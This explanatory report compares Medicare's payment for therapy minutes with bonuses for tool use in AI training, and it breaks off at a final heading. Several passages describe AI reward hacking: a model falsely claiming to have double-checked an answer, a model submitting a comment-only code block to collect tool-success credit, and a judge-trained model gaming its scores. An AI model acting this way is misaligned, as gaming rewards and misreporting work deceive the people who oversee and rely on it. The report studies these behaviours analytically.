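# Does Paying for or Rewarding the Form of an Action Lead to Its Overuse? Evidence from Health-Care Billing and AI Training

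## What does it mean to pay for or reward the form of an action?

Health insurers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) both want useful actions, but they can often observe only that an action took place. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Until 2019 it paid nursing homes a daily rate for therapy that depended mainly on the amount of therapy, whatever the patient's needs, according to *The Medicare Payment System for Skilled Nursing Facilities Needs To Be Reevaluated*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). HHS OIG auditors explain elsewhere that a patient with 720 minutes or more of therapy in seven days fell into the top band. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a model to answer questions about photographs. In one version of the training, they gave a bonus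 to every correct attempt that used a zoom tool at least once, whether or not the zoom had helped.

The *form* of an action is what an observer can count or read off without judging whether the action is needed, such as a visit, a billing code, a word count or a tool call. An action is *appropriate* if its expected benefit in the case at hand justifies its downsides. A *form-based proxy* is a payment or reward that depends on an action's form and stands in for its appropriateness.

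Such a proxy can still depend partly on results. The zoom bonus required a correct answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training models that search for information over many steps, gives a bonus for tool calls only if the answer receives some credit, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. Both bonuses still reward form, because a model that would have answered correctly without a tool call gets a larger reward by making one.

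### Why payers and trainers settle for form

Judging appropriateness is slow and expensive. The standard approach in medicine is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps. Researchers review the literature on a single procedure and list "indications", narrow descriptions of patients who might receive it. One entry for heart surgery specifies severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased vessels, a particular range of heart function, a very positive stress test and low to moderate surgical risk.

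Each expert on a panel then rates every indication from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms), first alone and again after a panel meeting of one or two days. If the panel does not seriously disagree, a median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that kind of patient, and a median of 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. Someone must still compare the list with the records of actual patients, whereas an insurer can count therapy minutes from a timesheet alone.

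Trainers of AI models face a similar imbalance. Software can count the tool calls in an attempt almost effortlessly, but it needs a standard of comparison to determine whether a call was necessary. *ARCHER* (2026), a training method for small language models, uses a reference solution for each problem, which either uses a calculator or does not. If it does not, an attempt that avoids the calculator gets full credit for tool use, and an attempt that calls it loses 0.2. Many tasks have no such reference solution. Even when one exists, it shows only what one way of solving the problem required, and a weaker model might have good reason to use the calculator anyway.

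### What counts as overuse

*Overuse* means performing an action when its expected benefit does not outweigh its drawbacks. Expected benefit is judged before the result is known, so a scan that finds nothing or a tool call that returns nothing new may still have been reasonable.

Medical writers usually define overuse more narrowly. Lipitz-Snyderman and Bach recount in *Overuse* that a roundtable of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, coined the term in 1998 for care whose potential for harm exceeds its possible benefit. The roundtable adapted the idea from the RAND method, in which a procedure is appropriate if its health benefits exceed its health risks "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing, exclusive of cost". Brownlee, Chalkidou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evidence for overuse of medical services around the world* that Australia, Canada and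 the United Kingdom formally weigh cost-effectiveness when they decide which services to cover, whereas US judgements of appropriateness leave it out.

The wider definition of overuse, which counts money, time and computing power as well as harm, is more useful for a comparison with AI, because an unnecessary tool call rarely harms anyone but does use time and computing power. But it also counts more medical care as overuse. A treatment that helps a patient very slightly at enormous expense is overuse under the wider definition but can be appropriate under RAND's, so estimates of medical overuse based on RAND's narrower definition will tend to be lower.

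Under either definition, the clear cases are a minority. Brownlee and colleagues place most tests and treatments in a "grey zone" between the plainly effective and the plainly useless. Some services in this zone, such as glucosamine for knee arthritis, do little for most people. Others, such as opioids for chronic pain, help some patients and harm others. For many more services, there is too little evidence to tell who benefits. Patients also disagree about which risks are worth taking, so the same operation can be right for one person and wrong for another with the same test results.

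Two findings are often mistaken for evidence of overuse, though they are much easier to obtain than such evidence. One is that use exceeds what would have occurred without the payment. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients would benefit enough from therapy to justify it, and that 25 of those 40 receive it when payment does not depend on quantity. Once the insurer starts to pay by the session, the total number of patients receiving therapy rises from 25 to 40. The payment has caused 15 extra courses of therapy, but the increase would be the same whether all 15 went to patients who had been going without care they needed, which would not be overuse, or to patients who did not need it.

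Health economists call extra use that originates with the provider *supplier-induced demand*. In *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, Labelle, Stoddart and Rice treat the clinical effectiveness of the services as a separate part of their framework. A doctor can persuade a patient to accept a treatment that does the patient good, so induced use is not always overuse. There can also be plenty of overuse without a rise in use after a payment change, if providers were already giving too much therapy for some other reason, such as habit or fear of lawsuits.

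The other finding is that a provider does more than its peers. An average shows what is common, which may be too much or too little. Brownlee and colleagues accept that an unexpectedly high rate can reflect overuse, but they note that differences between areas often come from discretionary care, such as how soon a diabetic patient should return for a check-up, where the evidence does not establish one right answer. *Overuse in cancer care*, a review of European studies, reports that the assumption that overuse is greater where rates are higher has never been clearly demonstrated. A provider with a low rate may also be overusing care. Fitch and colleagues observe that doctors in one area may operate on people who do not need surgery while others who do need it go without.

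Both cautions also apply to a model's *tool-use rate*, the share of its attempts that contain at least one tool call. If a bonus raises the rate above that of a model trained without it, the bonus has changed behaviour. The increase is not necessarily overuse, because the model without the bonus might have called its tools too rarely.

### Three responses to a proxy

Someone who earns more for a countable action can raise the count in three ways, and only one of them consists of doing more.

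A provider may perform *more of the real action*. A nursing home that earns more for longer therapy can schedule more sessions, and therapists can carry them out properly. Only some patients will gain from this. Staff of HHS OIG warned that Medicare's rule exposed some patients to therapy they did not want, that would not help them and that might even hurt them. In AI, the equivalent is a model that zooms into an image again and uses what the enlarged picture shows. Overuse, in the strict sense, is the part of this extra activity that was not worth doing.

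*Upcoding* means recording a better-paid diagnosis or service than the facts support, without a matching change in care. A nursing home that provides 600 minutes of therapy and bills for 720 has upcoded. In its list of billing errors, HHS OIG separates claims for more therapy than the facility provided from claims for more than was reasonable or necessary. The first kind is upcoding and the second is overuse, and an insurer who looks only at the bill cannot tell them apart.

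AI examples of upcoding are harder to find, probably because software, rather than the model, usually keeps the log of tool calls. The closest equivalent is text that describes the work to whoever grades it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stated measure without delivering what the measure was for. A grading prompt in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) lists commentary aimed at the evaluator as one sign of it. For example, a model might claim to have double-checked an answer when it hasn't, which makes the work sound better without improving it.

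*Empty performance* means carrying out the visible form of an action without doing the work that the form is supposed to indicate. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a training log with a clear example. The training reward included credit for successful code execution. The model submitted a code block containing only a comment that the task needed no code because the answer was visible in the image. The log recorded a tool success rate of 1.0, and the answer was correct.

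In less blatant cases, the tool runs but the model doesn't use the result. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) tests for this "ritualistic" use by checking whether the model solves more problems with the tool than without it. A medical equivalent would be a therapist who sits beside a patient for the required 45 minutes while the patient does no exercise. The timesheet would be accurate, so this would not be upcoding.

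All three responses can produce the same change in a database, such as a rise in the number of patients with 720 minutes of therapy, but their consequences differ a good deal. Unneeded therapy wastes staff time and can exhaust a frail patient. Upcoding costs the insurer money without changing the patient's care. In an empty session, the patient may miss treatment that would have helped.

### How medical payers set payment

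Under *fee-for-service*, an insurer pays for each service a provider delivers, usually at a listed price. The provider's revenue is the price of each service times the number delivered, added up over all services. A doctor who sees a patient twice earns two fees, and the insurer can see from the bill that there were two visits but not whether the second was needed.

*Prospective payment* replaces the separate fees with a fixed amount for a case or a period, which the payer sets in advance from the patient's recorded characteristics. Medicare now pays nursing homes this way, as described in *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) by MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare. Medicare adds up daily rates for six components, including nursing, physical therapy, and room and board. For fiscal year 2026, the urban base rates range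 from $28.28 for speech therapy to $132.00 for nursing and total $524.30 a day. Medicare adjusts the rates for local wages and multiplies five of the six by a case-mix index, which is higher for patients who are likely to cost more. For example, the base rate for physical therapy is $75.73, so a hypothetical index of 1.5 would raise it to about $113.60 in a place with average wages.

Because the rate is fixed, the nursing home bears the cost of an extra session and gains nothing from it. It can gain from what it records about the patient. The reason for the stay and the patient's ability to function determine the index for physical therapy, and other illnesses raise the payment for drugs and supplies. HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of health-care finance managers, reports that Medicare's administrators published a summary in 2026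 of public comments on how to change this model to deal with "case-mix upcoding".

Medicare's earlier method of paying nursing homes was also a prospective payment system, with daily rates that the government fixed in advance. But the rate depended on the patient's group, and MedPAC's *Skilled nursing facility services payment system* (2008) lists the minutes of therapy that the patient had used or was expected to use first among the factors that determined the group. So although the system was prospective in name, it worked rather like a fee per minute of therapy.

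*Diagnosis-based payment* is prospective payment in which the amount depends mostly on the patient's recorded illnesses. Medicare uses it for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that members can choose instead of the public one. A plan receives more for a sicker member. The Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Government Watchdog Agency Once Again Finds Wasteful Medicare Advantage Overpayment* describes "chart reviews", in which plans go through medical records and add or delete diagnoses. Adding a diagnosis is upcoding only when the facts do not support it, since the doctor may have forgotten to code a disease that the patient has.

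### How AI developers reward a model

A language model writes by choosing one word or fragment after another according to probabilities. In reinforcement learning, developers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Training software gives the model a question, collects several attempts and scores each with a *reward function*, a formula that turns an attempt into a number. It then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The goal is to maximize the expected reward, which is the average score over all the questions and all the attempts the model might make.

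An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct: 1 if it matches the known answer, 0 if it does not. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) one version of the training uses exactly this reward, and another adds 0.1 to correct answers that call a tool. A small calculation shows what the addition does. In the type of training that Kim and colleagues use, the software compares attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's mean reward from each and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

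advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

If two of four attempts are correct, the outcome reward alone gives the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the correct attempts also contains a tool call and earns the bonus, the rewards become 1.1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about 1.09, 0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. Training still favours both correct attempts over the wrong ones, but it strengthens the one with the tool call more, whether or not the call contributed to the answer.

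An outcome reward does not reward form, but trainers have reasons to add a reward that does. One reason is that an outcome reward carries little information, since a long attempt with a dozen steps gets a single 0 or 1 at the end. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) attributes brittle behaviour, including abnormal rates of tool calls, to such rewards. Another reason is that trainers may want the model to practise a skill it would otherwise drop. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, at first received a perfect tool score for attempts with no calls, and it stopped calling tools. Its developers then added a bonus for any attempt with at least one call. Many rewards are therefore the sum of several terms. The survey of earlier work in *ToolRM* (2025) shows that designs that score an answer's format as well as its correctness are common, and Song and colleagues add a third term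 for tool use.

For many requests, such as a letter of condolence or advice about a career, no answer key exists. Developers then often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People read two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the developers train a *reward model*, which assigns a score r to any response. In the usual version the scores have to fit the rule

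probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The reward model then takes the place of the human judges, and training adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores. Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, to keep it from drifting too far in pursuit of the score. Some use another AI model in place of the people who compare responses.

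A reward model scores a response based only on the request and the response, not on what happened when somebody followed the advice. If the people whose comparisons trained it tended to prefer longer or more neatly formatted responses, for good reasons or bad, the score can come to depend on length and formatting. The developers are then rewarding form without having decided to, even though the reward function has no explicit term for it.

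## Why would such a proxy cause overuse, and when would it not?

Paying a therapist for each session gives the therapist a reason to provide more sessions, but not necessarily too many. Whether overuse results depends on how much therapy patients would get without the payment, who bears the cost of a session, and how much weight the therapist gives to the patient's interests. Health economists combine these three factors in a simple model.

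### A payment threshold for clinicians

Ellis and McGuire wrote *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (1986) while Medicare was moving US hospitals from reimbursement of their costs to a fixed payment per case. In their model, a fully insured patient accepts whatever the doctor recommends, and the doctor weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit. The number *a* is the weight the doctor gives to a dollar of patient benefit relative to a dollar of hospital profit. They call a doctor who values the two equally (*a* = 1) a "perfect agent". They thought *a* was most likely between 0 and 1, because hospitals have bargaining power over the doctors who depend on them.

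Their doctor decides how much treatment to give, but the same reasoning fits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to provide a session of therapy. Let b be the session's expected benefit in dollars, c its cost to the provider and p the payment for it. The clinician provides the session if

a × b + p − c ≥ 0, or equivalently b ≥ (c − p) / a

The session is appropriate if b ≥ c. Overuse occurs when the clinician's threshold is lower than the appropriate one, so that (c − p) / a < c. Rearranging gives the condition for overuse:

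p > (1 − a) × c

Suppose that patients' benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a session costs 40 and that a = 0.5. Sessions are then appropriate for the 60% of patients whose benefit is at least 40.

| Payment p | Clinician treats if b is at least | Patients treated | Net benefit per patient in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 60% | 18 |
| 30 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
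| 40 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

With no payment, two-thirds of the patients who should have therapy go without it. A payment of 20 triples the amount of therapy without causing overuse. At 30, a quarter of the treated patients gain less than the session costs. Paying the full cost produces a net benefit of 10, the same as paying nothing.

Overuse in this example begins at a payment of 20, when the provider still loses 20 on every session. An unprofitable fee can therefore cause overuse if it offsets too much of a cost that was restraining the provider.

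When p equals c, the clinician has no financial reason to withhold treatment and treats every patient who can expect any benefit. Ellis and McGuire found the same result for full cost reimbursement, where the clinician keeps treating until more treatment would no longer help. Much of this care is overuse if the definition takes cost into account, but less of it is under RAND's narrower definition. The clinician treats patients who can expect net harm only if p is greater than c.

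When the payment is below the cost of treatment, a more devoted clinician overuses more. At a payment of 30, a clinician with a = 0.25 treats the appropriate 60% of patients, and one with a = 1 treats 90%. The more devoted clinician already gives full weight to the benefit, and the payment offsets most of the cost. Devotion protects patients only when the payment exceeds the cost. At a payment of 50, the clinician with a = 1 will accept an expected net harm of up to 10, and the clinician with a = 0.25 will accept up to 40.

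Ellis and McGuire recommended combining a fixed sum with partial reimbursement, in which the payer covers a fraction 1 − a of the cost of treatment. In the example, that is half of 40, or the payment of 20 that produced the right amount of therapy. Because the payer doesn't know a, Ellis and McGuire proposed estimating it by comparing how strongly providers respond to payment with how strongly a well-informed patient without insurance would respond to price. A patient who pays one dollar more will want one dollar more of benefit, whereas a one-dollar change in payment moves the threshold of a clinician with a = 0.5 by two dollars. They read the scant evidence they had in 1986 as showing that providers respond at least as strongly as patients do, and so that a is below 1.

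Prospective payment can also cause overuse. A fixed sum per admission discourages long stays, but the hospital receives all of it for admitting the patient, so patients who need very little care are the most profitable. Ellis and McGuire concluded that even a perfect agent would admit such patients too often. A payer that stops paying by the day may therefore get unnecessary admissions instead of long stays.

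### When the payer can measure only part of the work

Therapists do many things besides provide sessions, and a payer can measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that employers pay fixed wages, even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives, because most jobs combine tasks that compete for the same time and attention. A bonus for the measured task makes an hour spent on it more valuable to the worker, who then spends less time on the unmeasured tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who cuts back on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may do better with a weak bonus or none, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

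The effect depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the first will increase both. For example, a therapist who spends longer with a patient may also notice more about what is going wrong.

Where the tasks do compete for a therapist's time, whether a session is overuse depends partly on the work it displaces. Half an hour of exercise that helps a patient slightly is overuse if the therapist would otherwise have spent that time teaching the patient's daughter how to help him out of bed.

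The care a therapist takes within a session is also an unmeasured task, so this theory also applies to empty performance. Suppose the therapist in the earlier example can provide a real session at a cost of 40 or just sit beside the patient at a cost of 10, and the payer cannot tell which happened. The real session is worth a × b + p − 40 to the therapist, and the empty one is worth p − 10. The therapist provides the real session only if a × b is at least 30, which means a benefit of at least 60.

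The payment doesn't affect the therapist's choice between a real session and an empty one, because the therapist receives it either way. At a payment of 20, which was the right amount when no one could fake a session, 40% of patients get real therapy and 60% get an empty session. Patients with benefits between 40 and 60 lose therapy they should have had. Raising the payment would not restore it, but an expected penalty of slightly more than 10 for an empty session would, because faking would then lose money.

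### How a fee cut can raise volume

In the calculations so far, an extra dollar matters equally to a rich and a poor clinician. McGuire and Pauly (1991) built a model of doctors who can persuade patients to accept more services and whose desire for more money may depend on how much they already have. In such models, doctors usually dislike pushing unneeded care and do it only as long as the extra income makes up for the discomfort.

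A lower fee gives a doctor less reason to push extra services, because each one earns less. But it also makes the doctor poorer, so each dollar matters more. McGuire and Pauly showed that without this second effect, called an *income effect*, doctors maximise profit. When it is very strong, they aim for a target income. A doctor who earns a $100 margin on each of 2,000 services makes $200,000. If a fee cut reduces the margin to $80, the doctor needs 2,500 services to make the same income.

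In the threshold model, an income effect works by lowering a. For example, if a service costs 40 and pays 50, a clinician with a = 0.5 will accept an expected net harm to the patient of up to 20. If the payer cuts the fee to 45 and a stays the same, the limit falls to 10 and the clinician does less. If the loss of income lowers a to 0.2, the limit rises to 25 and the clinician does more. We can't tell from theory alone which will happen. The volume of services is more likely to rise when the service supplies a large part of the clinician's income, because cutting a minor fee hardly changes how much the clinician values an extra dollar.

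Most US doctors also have several payers. If Medicare cuts a fee and private insurers do not, a doctor has reason to shift effort towards private patients. The lost income also gives the doctor a reason to provide more services to all patients. Medicare claims alone would show only part of this response. Tai-Seale, Rice and Stearns (1998) compared McGuire and Pauly's predictions with doctors' responses to actual Medicare cuts and concluded that changing one payer's policy is at best a partial way to contain costs.

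### The effect of a bonus in AI training

A language model has no income to protect and bears no cost when it calls a tool, unless the trainer puts a charge into the reward. What restrains the effect of a bonus is usually the KL penalty. Training with such a penalty maximises

expected reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes β as the price of that movement.

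Consider a single form, such as a tool call. Let q₀ be the share of attempts that contain it before training and q the share afterwards. Suppose that each attempt with a call earns a bonus d and that attempts with and without calls otherwise earn the same. The part of the objective that depends on q is

d × q − β × [ q × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)) ]

At the maximum, a small increase in q gains as much in bonus as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

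d = β × [ ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) ]

and therefore

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp(d / β)

The quantity q / (1 − q) is the odds of a tool call, so the bonus multiplies the odds by exp(d / β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general rule, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). For a tool call, the result depends heavily on the starting rate:

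| Starting rate | d/β = 1 | d/β = 2 | d/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The formula has no term for whether the call is needed. Suppose a model initially calls a calculator on 80% of the problems that require one and on 5% of those that don't. With d/β = 2, the rates become about 97% and 28%. The bonus reduces underuse but also increases overuse, and the call rate rises more on the problems that don't require a calculator.

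The rest of the reward can help to separate the two kinds of problem. If a call changes the rest of the reward by a fixed amount Δ, the exponent becomes (d + Δ) / β, so a call that greatly improves the answer gets a much bigger boost than a useless one. But a slightly harmful call can still become more common. With a bonus of 0.1, a call that reduces the rest of the reward by 0.05 still has a net gain of 0.05. Even without a bonus, if the reward includes no penalty for calls, the model is in the same position as a clinician whose payer covers the full cost. Any gain in accuracy then favours the call, however much computing it takes.

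*ARMOR* (2026), a study of unstable training, puts the usual β at 0.1 or less, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 when training on school mathematics problems. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a bonus of 0.1 would give a d/β of 1 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.001. A ratio of 100 is enough to make a tool call practically certain from almost any starting rate.

These ratios are only a rough guide, because many trainers rescale the rewards first. In the group comparison described earlier, the software divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four attempts at a question are correct and one contains a tool call, that attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. Making the bonus smaller therefore barely weakens its effect on easy questions, where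 every attempt succeeds and the tool is least likely to be needed.

Some trainers also move the starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty partly to stop the model from overfitting to misleading rewards, but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If the bonus remains, each replacement lets it multiply the odds again. With d/β = 2, a rate of 20% settles near 65%, and after a replacement it would rise toward 93%.

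A stronger penalty resists good changes as well as bad ones. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Moderate penalties may not help much either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to score well with an AI judge, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. That experiment used only one training judge and one starting model, but the result fits the formula, because a penalty of 0.1 is weak if the judge's scores differ by much more than that.

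### What happens without a penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty altogether. The formula then has no finite answer, and the question becomes how fast the behaviour changes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a few outcomes and improves its expected reward in very small steps. For any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

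pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a, in this formula, is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If the choice is between calling a tool and not calling it, and the only difference in reward is the bonus d, this works out as 2 × q × (1 − q) × d. That is positive for any bonus above zero. The tool-use rate therefore heads for 100% however small the bonus is, and halving the bonus only doubles the time it takes.

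The rate changes slowly near 0% and 100%, because q × (1 − q) is small there. A real training run may stop long before the rate reaches 100%. With a KL penalty, the rate settles below 100% even if training continues indefinitely, though the gap may be too small to notice if β is small.

Sinha and colleagues also show that one form can displace another without any bonus. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer with a tool in 40% of attempts, reaches it without one in 30%, and is wrong in the remaining 30%. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct routes have an advantage of 0.3. But the route with the tool gets an update of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, while the other gets 0.09, because the model already uses the tool more often. This drift slows as wrong answers become rare and the advantages shrink. A rise in tool use during training therefore doesn't prove that a bonus caused it. Only a run without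 the bonus can show how much the bonus added.

### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of rewarding the form of an action long before language models. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes two of the best-known cases. A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach without ever arriving.

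Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to give such intermediate rewards safely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out their result. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how near the bicycle is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. A cyclist who rides ten metres towards the goal and ten metres back gains 10 and then loses 10, so a circle earns nothing. Over a whole attempt the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If all attempts start in the same state and end with a potential of zero, the total is the same whatever happens in between, and the best policy without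 the bonus is still the best policy with it.

Under this rule, a tool bonus must cancel out by the end of the attempt. If the potential rises by 0.1 when the model first calls a tool, it has to return to zero at the end, so the model gains 0.1 for the call and loses 0.1 when it finishes. The early feedback can speed up learning in a robot that learns step by step, but it has no effect if the trainer scores only the total reward for the whole attempt. A trainer who wants more tool calls from such a method must therefore use a bonus that changes the ranking of attempts, and accept the risk that it ranks worse attempts above better ones.

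Bonuses that don't follow this formula may still be harmless in many tasks. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) explains that Ng and his co-authors proved that for any such bonus, *some* task exists in which it changes which policy is best. Following the formula also doesn't guarantee good results in practice. The theorem covers only the best policy, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out that real training often fails to reach that policy in reasonable time.

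Repetition is the easiest part of the problem to prevent, because a bonus can be given only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses for every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus does not accumulate, though it can still change which attempt receives the most reward. Kim and colleagues' zoom bonus, for example, rewarded the model for zooming once and added nothing for further zooms.

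### When overuse should and should not appear

Overuse should be most common where the provider bears little of the cost of an action, so that even a modest payment raises p above (1 − a) × c. Overuse should shrink, and may turn into underuse, when the payer switches to a fixed sum or the trainer penalizes each call. If a payment mainly corrects underuse, the patients it brings into treatment should gain at least as much as their treatment costs. As the payment rises further, each new group of patients should gain less than the one before.

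The pattern of extra activity should also match the payment rule. A fee per minute should lengthen sessions, and a one-time bonus for using a tool should produce a single tool call. A payment that jumps at a threshold should cause *bunching*, an excess of cases just past it. Habit and fear of lawsuits would not explain a cluster at a 720-minute threshold. If the threshold moves and the cluster moves with it, the payment is the likely cause, although the payer would still need to check whether the extra minutes took place.

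Rewarding a proxy should sometimes have little effect on real activity. A nursing home with no spare therapists cannot provide many more sessions, whatever the fee. If a language model never calls a tool during training, a bonus for tool calls is never given, so it cannot teach the model to make them. Where a provider can easily fake or misrecord an action, a higher payment should lead to more upcoding or more actions done in form only, with little change in real care.

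The two fields should differ most when the payer or trainer tries to undo the effect. Clinicians respond to the current fee, so cutting it should reduce volume unless they provide more services to make up the lost income. A training bonus changes how likely a language model is to call a tool, and that change remains after training ends and the bonus stops. The model should therefore keep making unnecessary tool calls until the developer retrains it or restricts the tool.

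## What happened when Medicare paid by minutes, visits and days?

Medicare had three rules under which payment jumped at a threshold. The old rule for nursing homes counted minutes of therapy, and the others counted therapy visits to patients' homes and days in long-term care hospitals. If payment influenced care, the numbers of minutes, visits and days should have bunched at or just above the thresholds.

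### Measuring the excess past a threshold

To measure bunching, researchers first estimate how many patients would have been at each level of care without the threshold. They can fit a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution far from the threshold, or use a period when the threshold did not exist. The surplus of actual over expected patients just past the threshold is called the *excess mass*. In this invented example, payment jumps at 720 minutes a week:

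| Weekly minutes | Expected patients | Actual patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680–699 | 52 | 37 | −15 |
| 700–719 | 50 | 5 | −45 |
| 720–739 | 48 | 108 | +60 |
| 740–759 | 46 | 46 | 0 |

The excess mass is 60 patients, or 1.25 times the number expected in that row, and it matches the 60 patients missing from the two rows above. If each of them moved from the middle of one row to the middle of another, 45 patients gained 20 minutes a week and 15 gained 40, an average of only 25 minutes. The nursing home still collects the higher rate for all 60. A large excess mass can therefore occur with little extra therapy.

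Some bunching may reflect less therapy. A nursing home that would have given a patient 800 minutes earns nothing extra for the last 80 minutes, so it may stop at 720. This would leave fewer patients than expected above the threshold. Upcoding can also produce bunching.

### Nursing homes and the 720-minute week

Medicare paid by therapy minutes from 1998 until October 2019, and the two highest payment bands began at 500 and 720 minutes a week. The share of days in those two bands rose from 29% in 2002 to 82% in 2015, according to *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022). The paper adds that there was little evidence that the extra therapy had clinical value.

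Their own study covers 201,084 patients who entered a nursing home with a hip fracture between January 2018 and March 2020. They studied only one injury so that changes in the mix of patients admitted would be less likely to distort the results. Under the old rule, weekly therapy minutes peaked sharply at 501–550 and 701–750. More than 55% of patients received just enough therapy to qualify for the top band. In *Is More Always Better?*, Prusynski, Frogner and colleagues (2024) call this practice "thresholding", defined as therapy no more than ten minutes above a threshold, to distinguish it from therapy that is simply intensive.

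In October 2019 Medicare replaced the therapy-minute rule with its current system, the Patient-Driven Payment Model, and both peaks disappeared. The distribution became bell-shaped, and the most common amount of therapy was 451–500 minutes.

Rahman and colleagues measured the change by looking for a break in the trend on 1 October 2019. Therapy in the first week of a stay fell by 12.3 minutes a day, or about 13%. One-to-one therapy fell by 15.9 minutes a day, while therapy with more than one patient at a time rose by 3.6. Nursing homes had therefore cut total therapy and replaced some individual sessions with cheaper shared ones.

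Something else that happened in the same month could still have caused the break in the trend. To address this, Zhang, Luck and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Therapy Utilization at Skilled Nursing Facilities*, compared Medicare patients with other patients in 121 Oregon nursing homes, up to February 2020. Therapy for Medicare patients fell there too. This comparison may understate the reform's effect, because a nursing home that cuts its therapy staff may also give less therapy to patients with other insurance.

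The pandemic began five months after the reform. *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes* (Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3.5 million nursing-home stays, analyzed those five months separately. It counted a discharge home as successful if the patient survived the next 30 days without entering a hospital or returning to a nursing home.

| Period of admission | Therapy minutes per day of therapy | Successful discharge home | Hospital readmission within 30 days |
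|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to September 2019 | 122.2 | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| October 2019 to February 2020 | 96.5 | 61.3% | 29.4% |
| March 2020 to September 2021 | 87.7 | 55.0% | 33.5% |

Therapy minutes fell by 21% between the first two periods, compared with 13% in the study of hip-fracture patients. The 21% figure covers the whole stay and isn't adjusted for changes in the patients, while the 13% figure covers only the first week after admission.

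Medicare also changed what nursing homes had to report. The records of a long stay had covered only the days around each scheduled assessment, but after the reform they covered the whole stay. If nursing homes had concentrated therapy in the weeks that set their rate, the old figures overstated therapy over the whole stay, and the true fall was smaller than the recorded one. *Reductions in Therapy Provision in Skilled Nursing Facilities After Medicare Payment Reform* (Prusynski, Amaravadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the trend over time, attributed a fall of nearly 24% to the reform and the pandemic together.

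### Was the lost therapy overuse?

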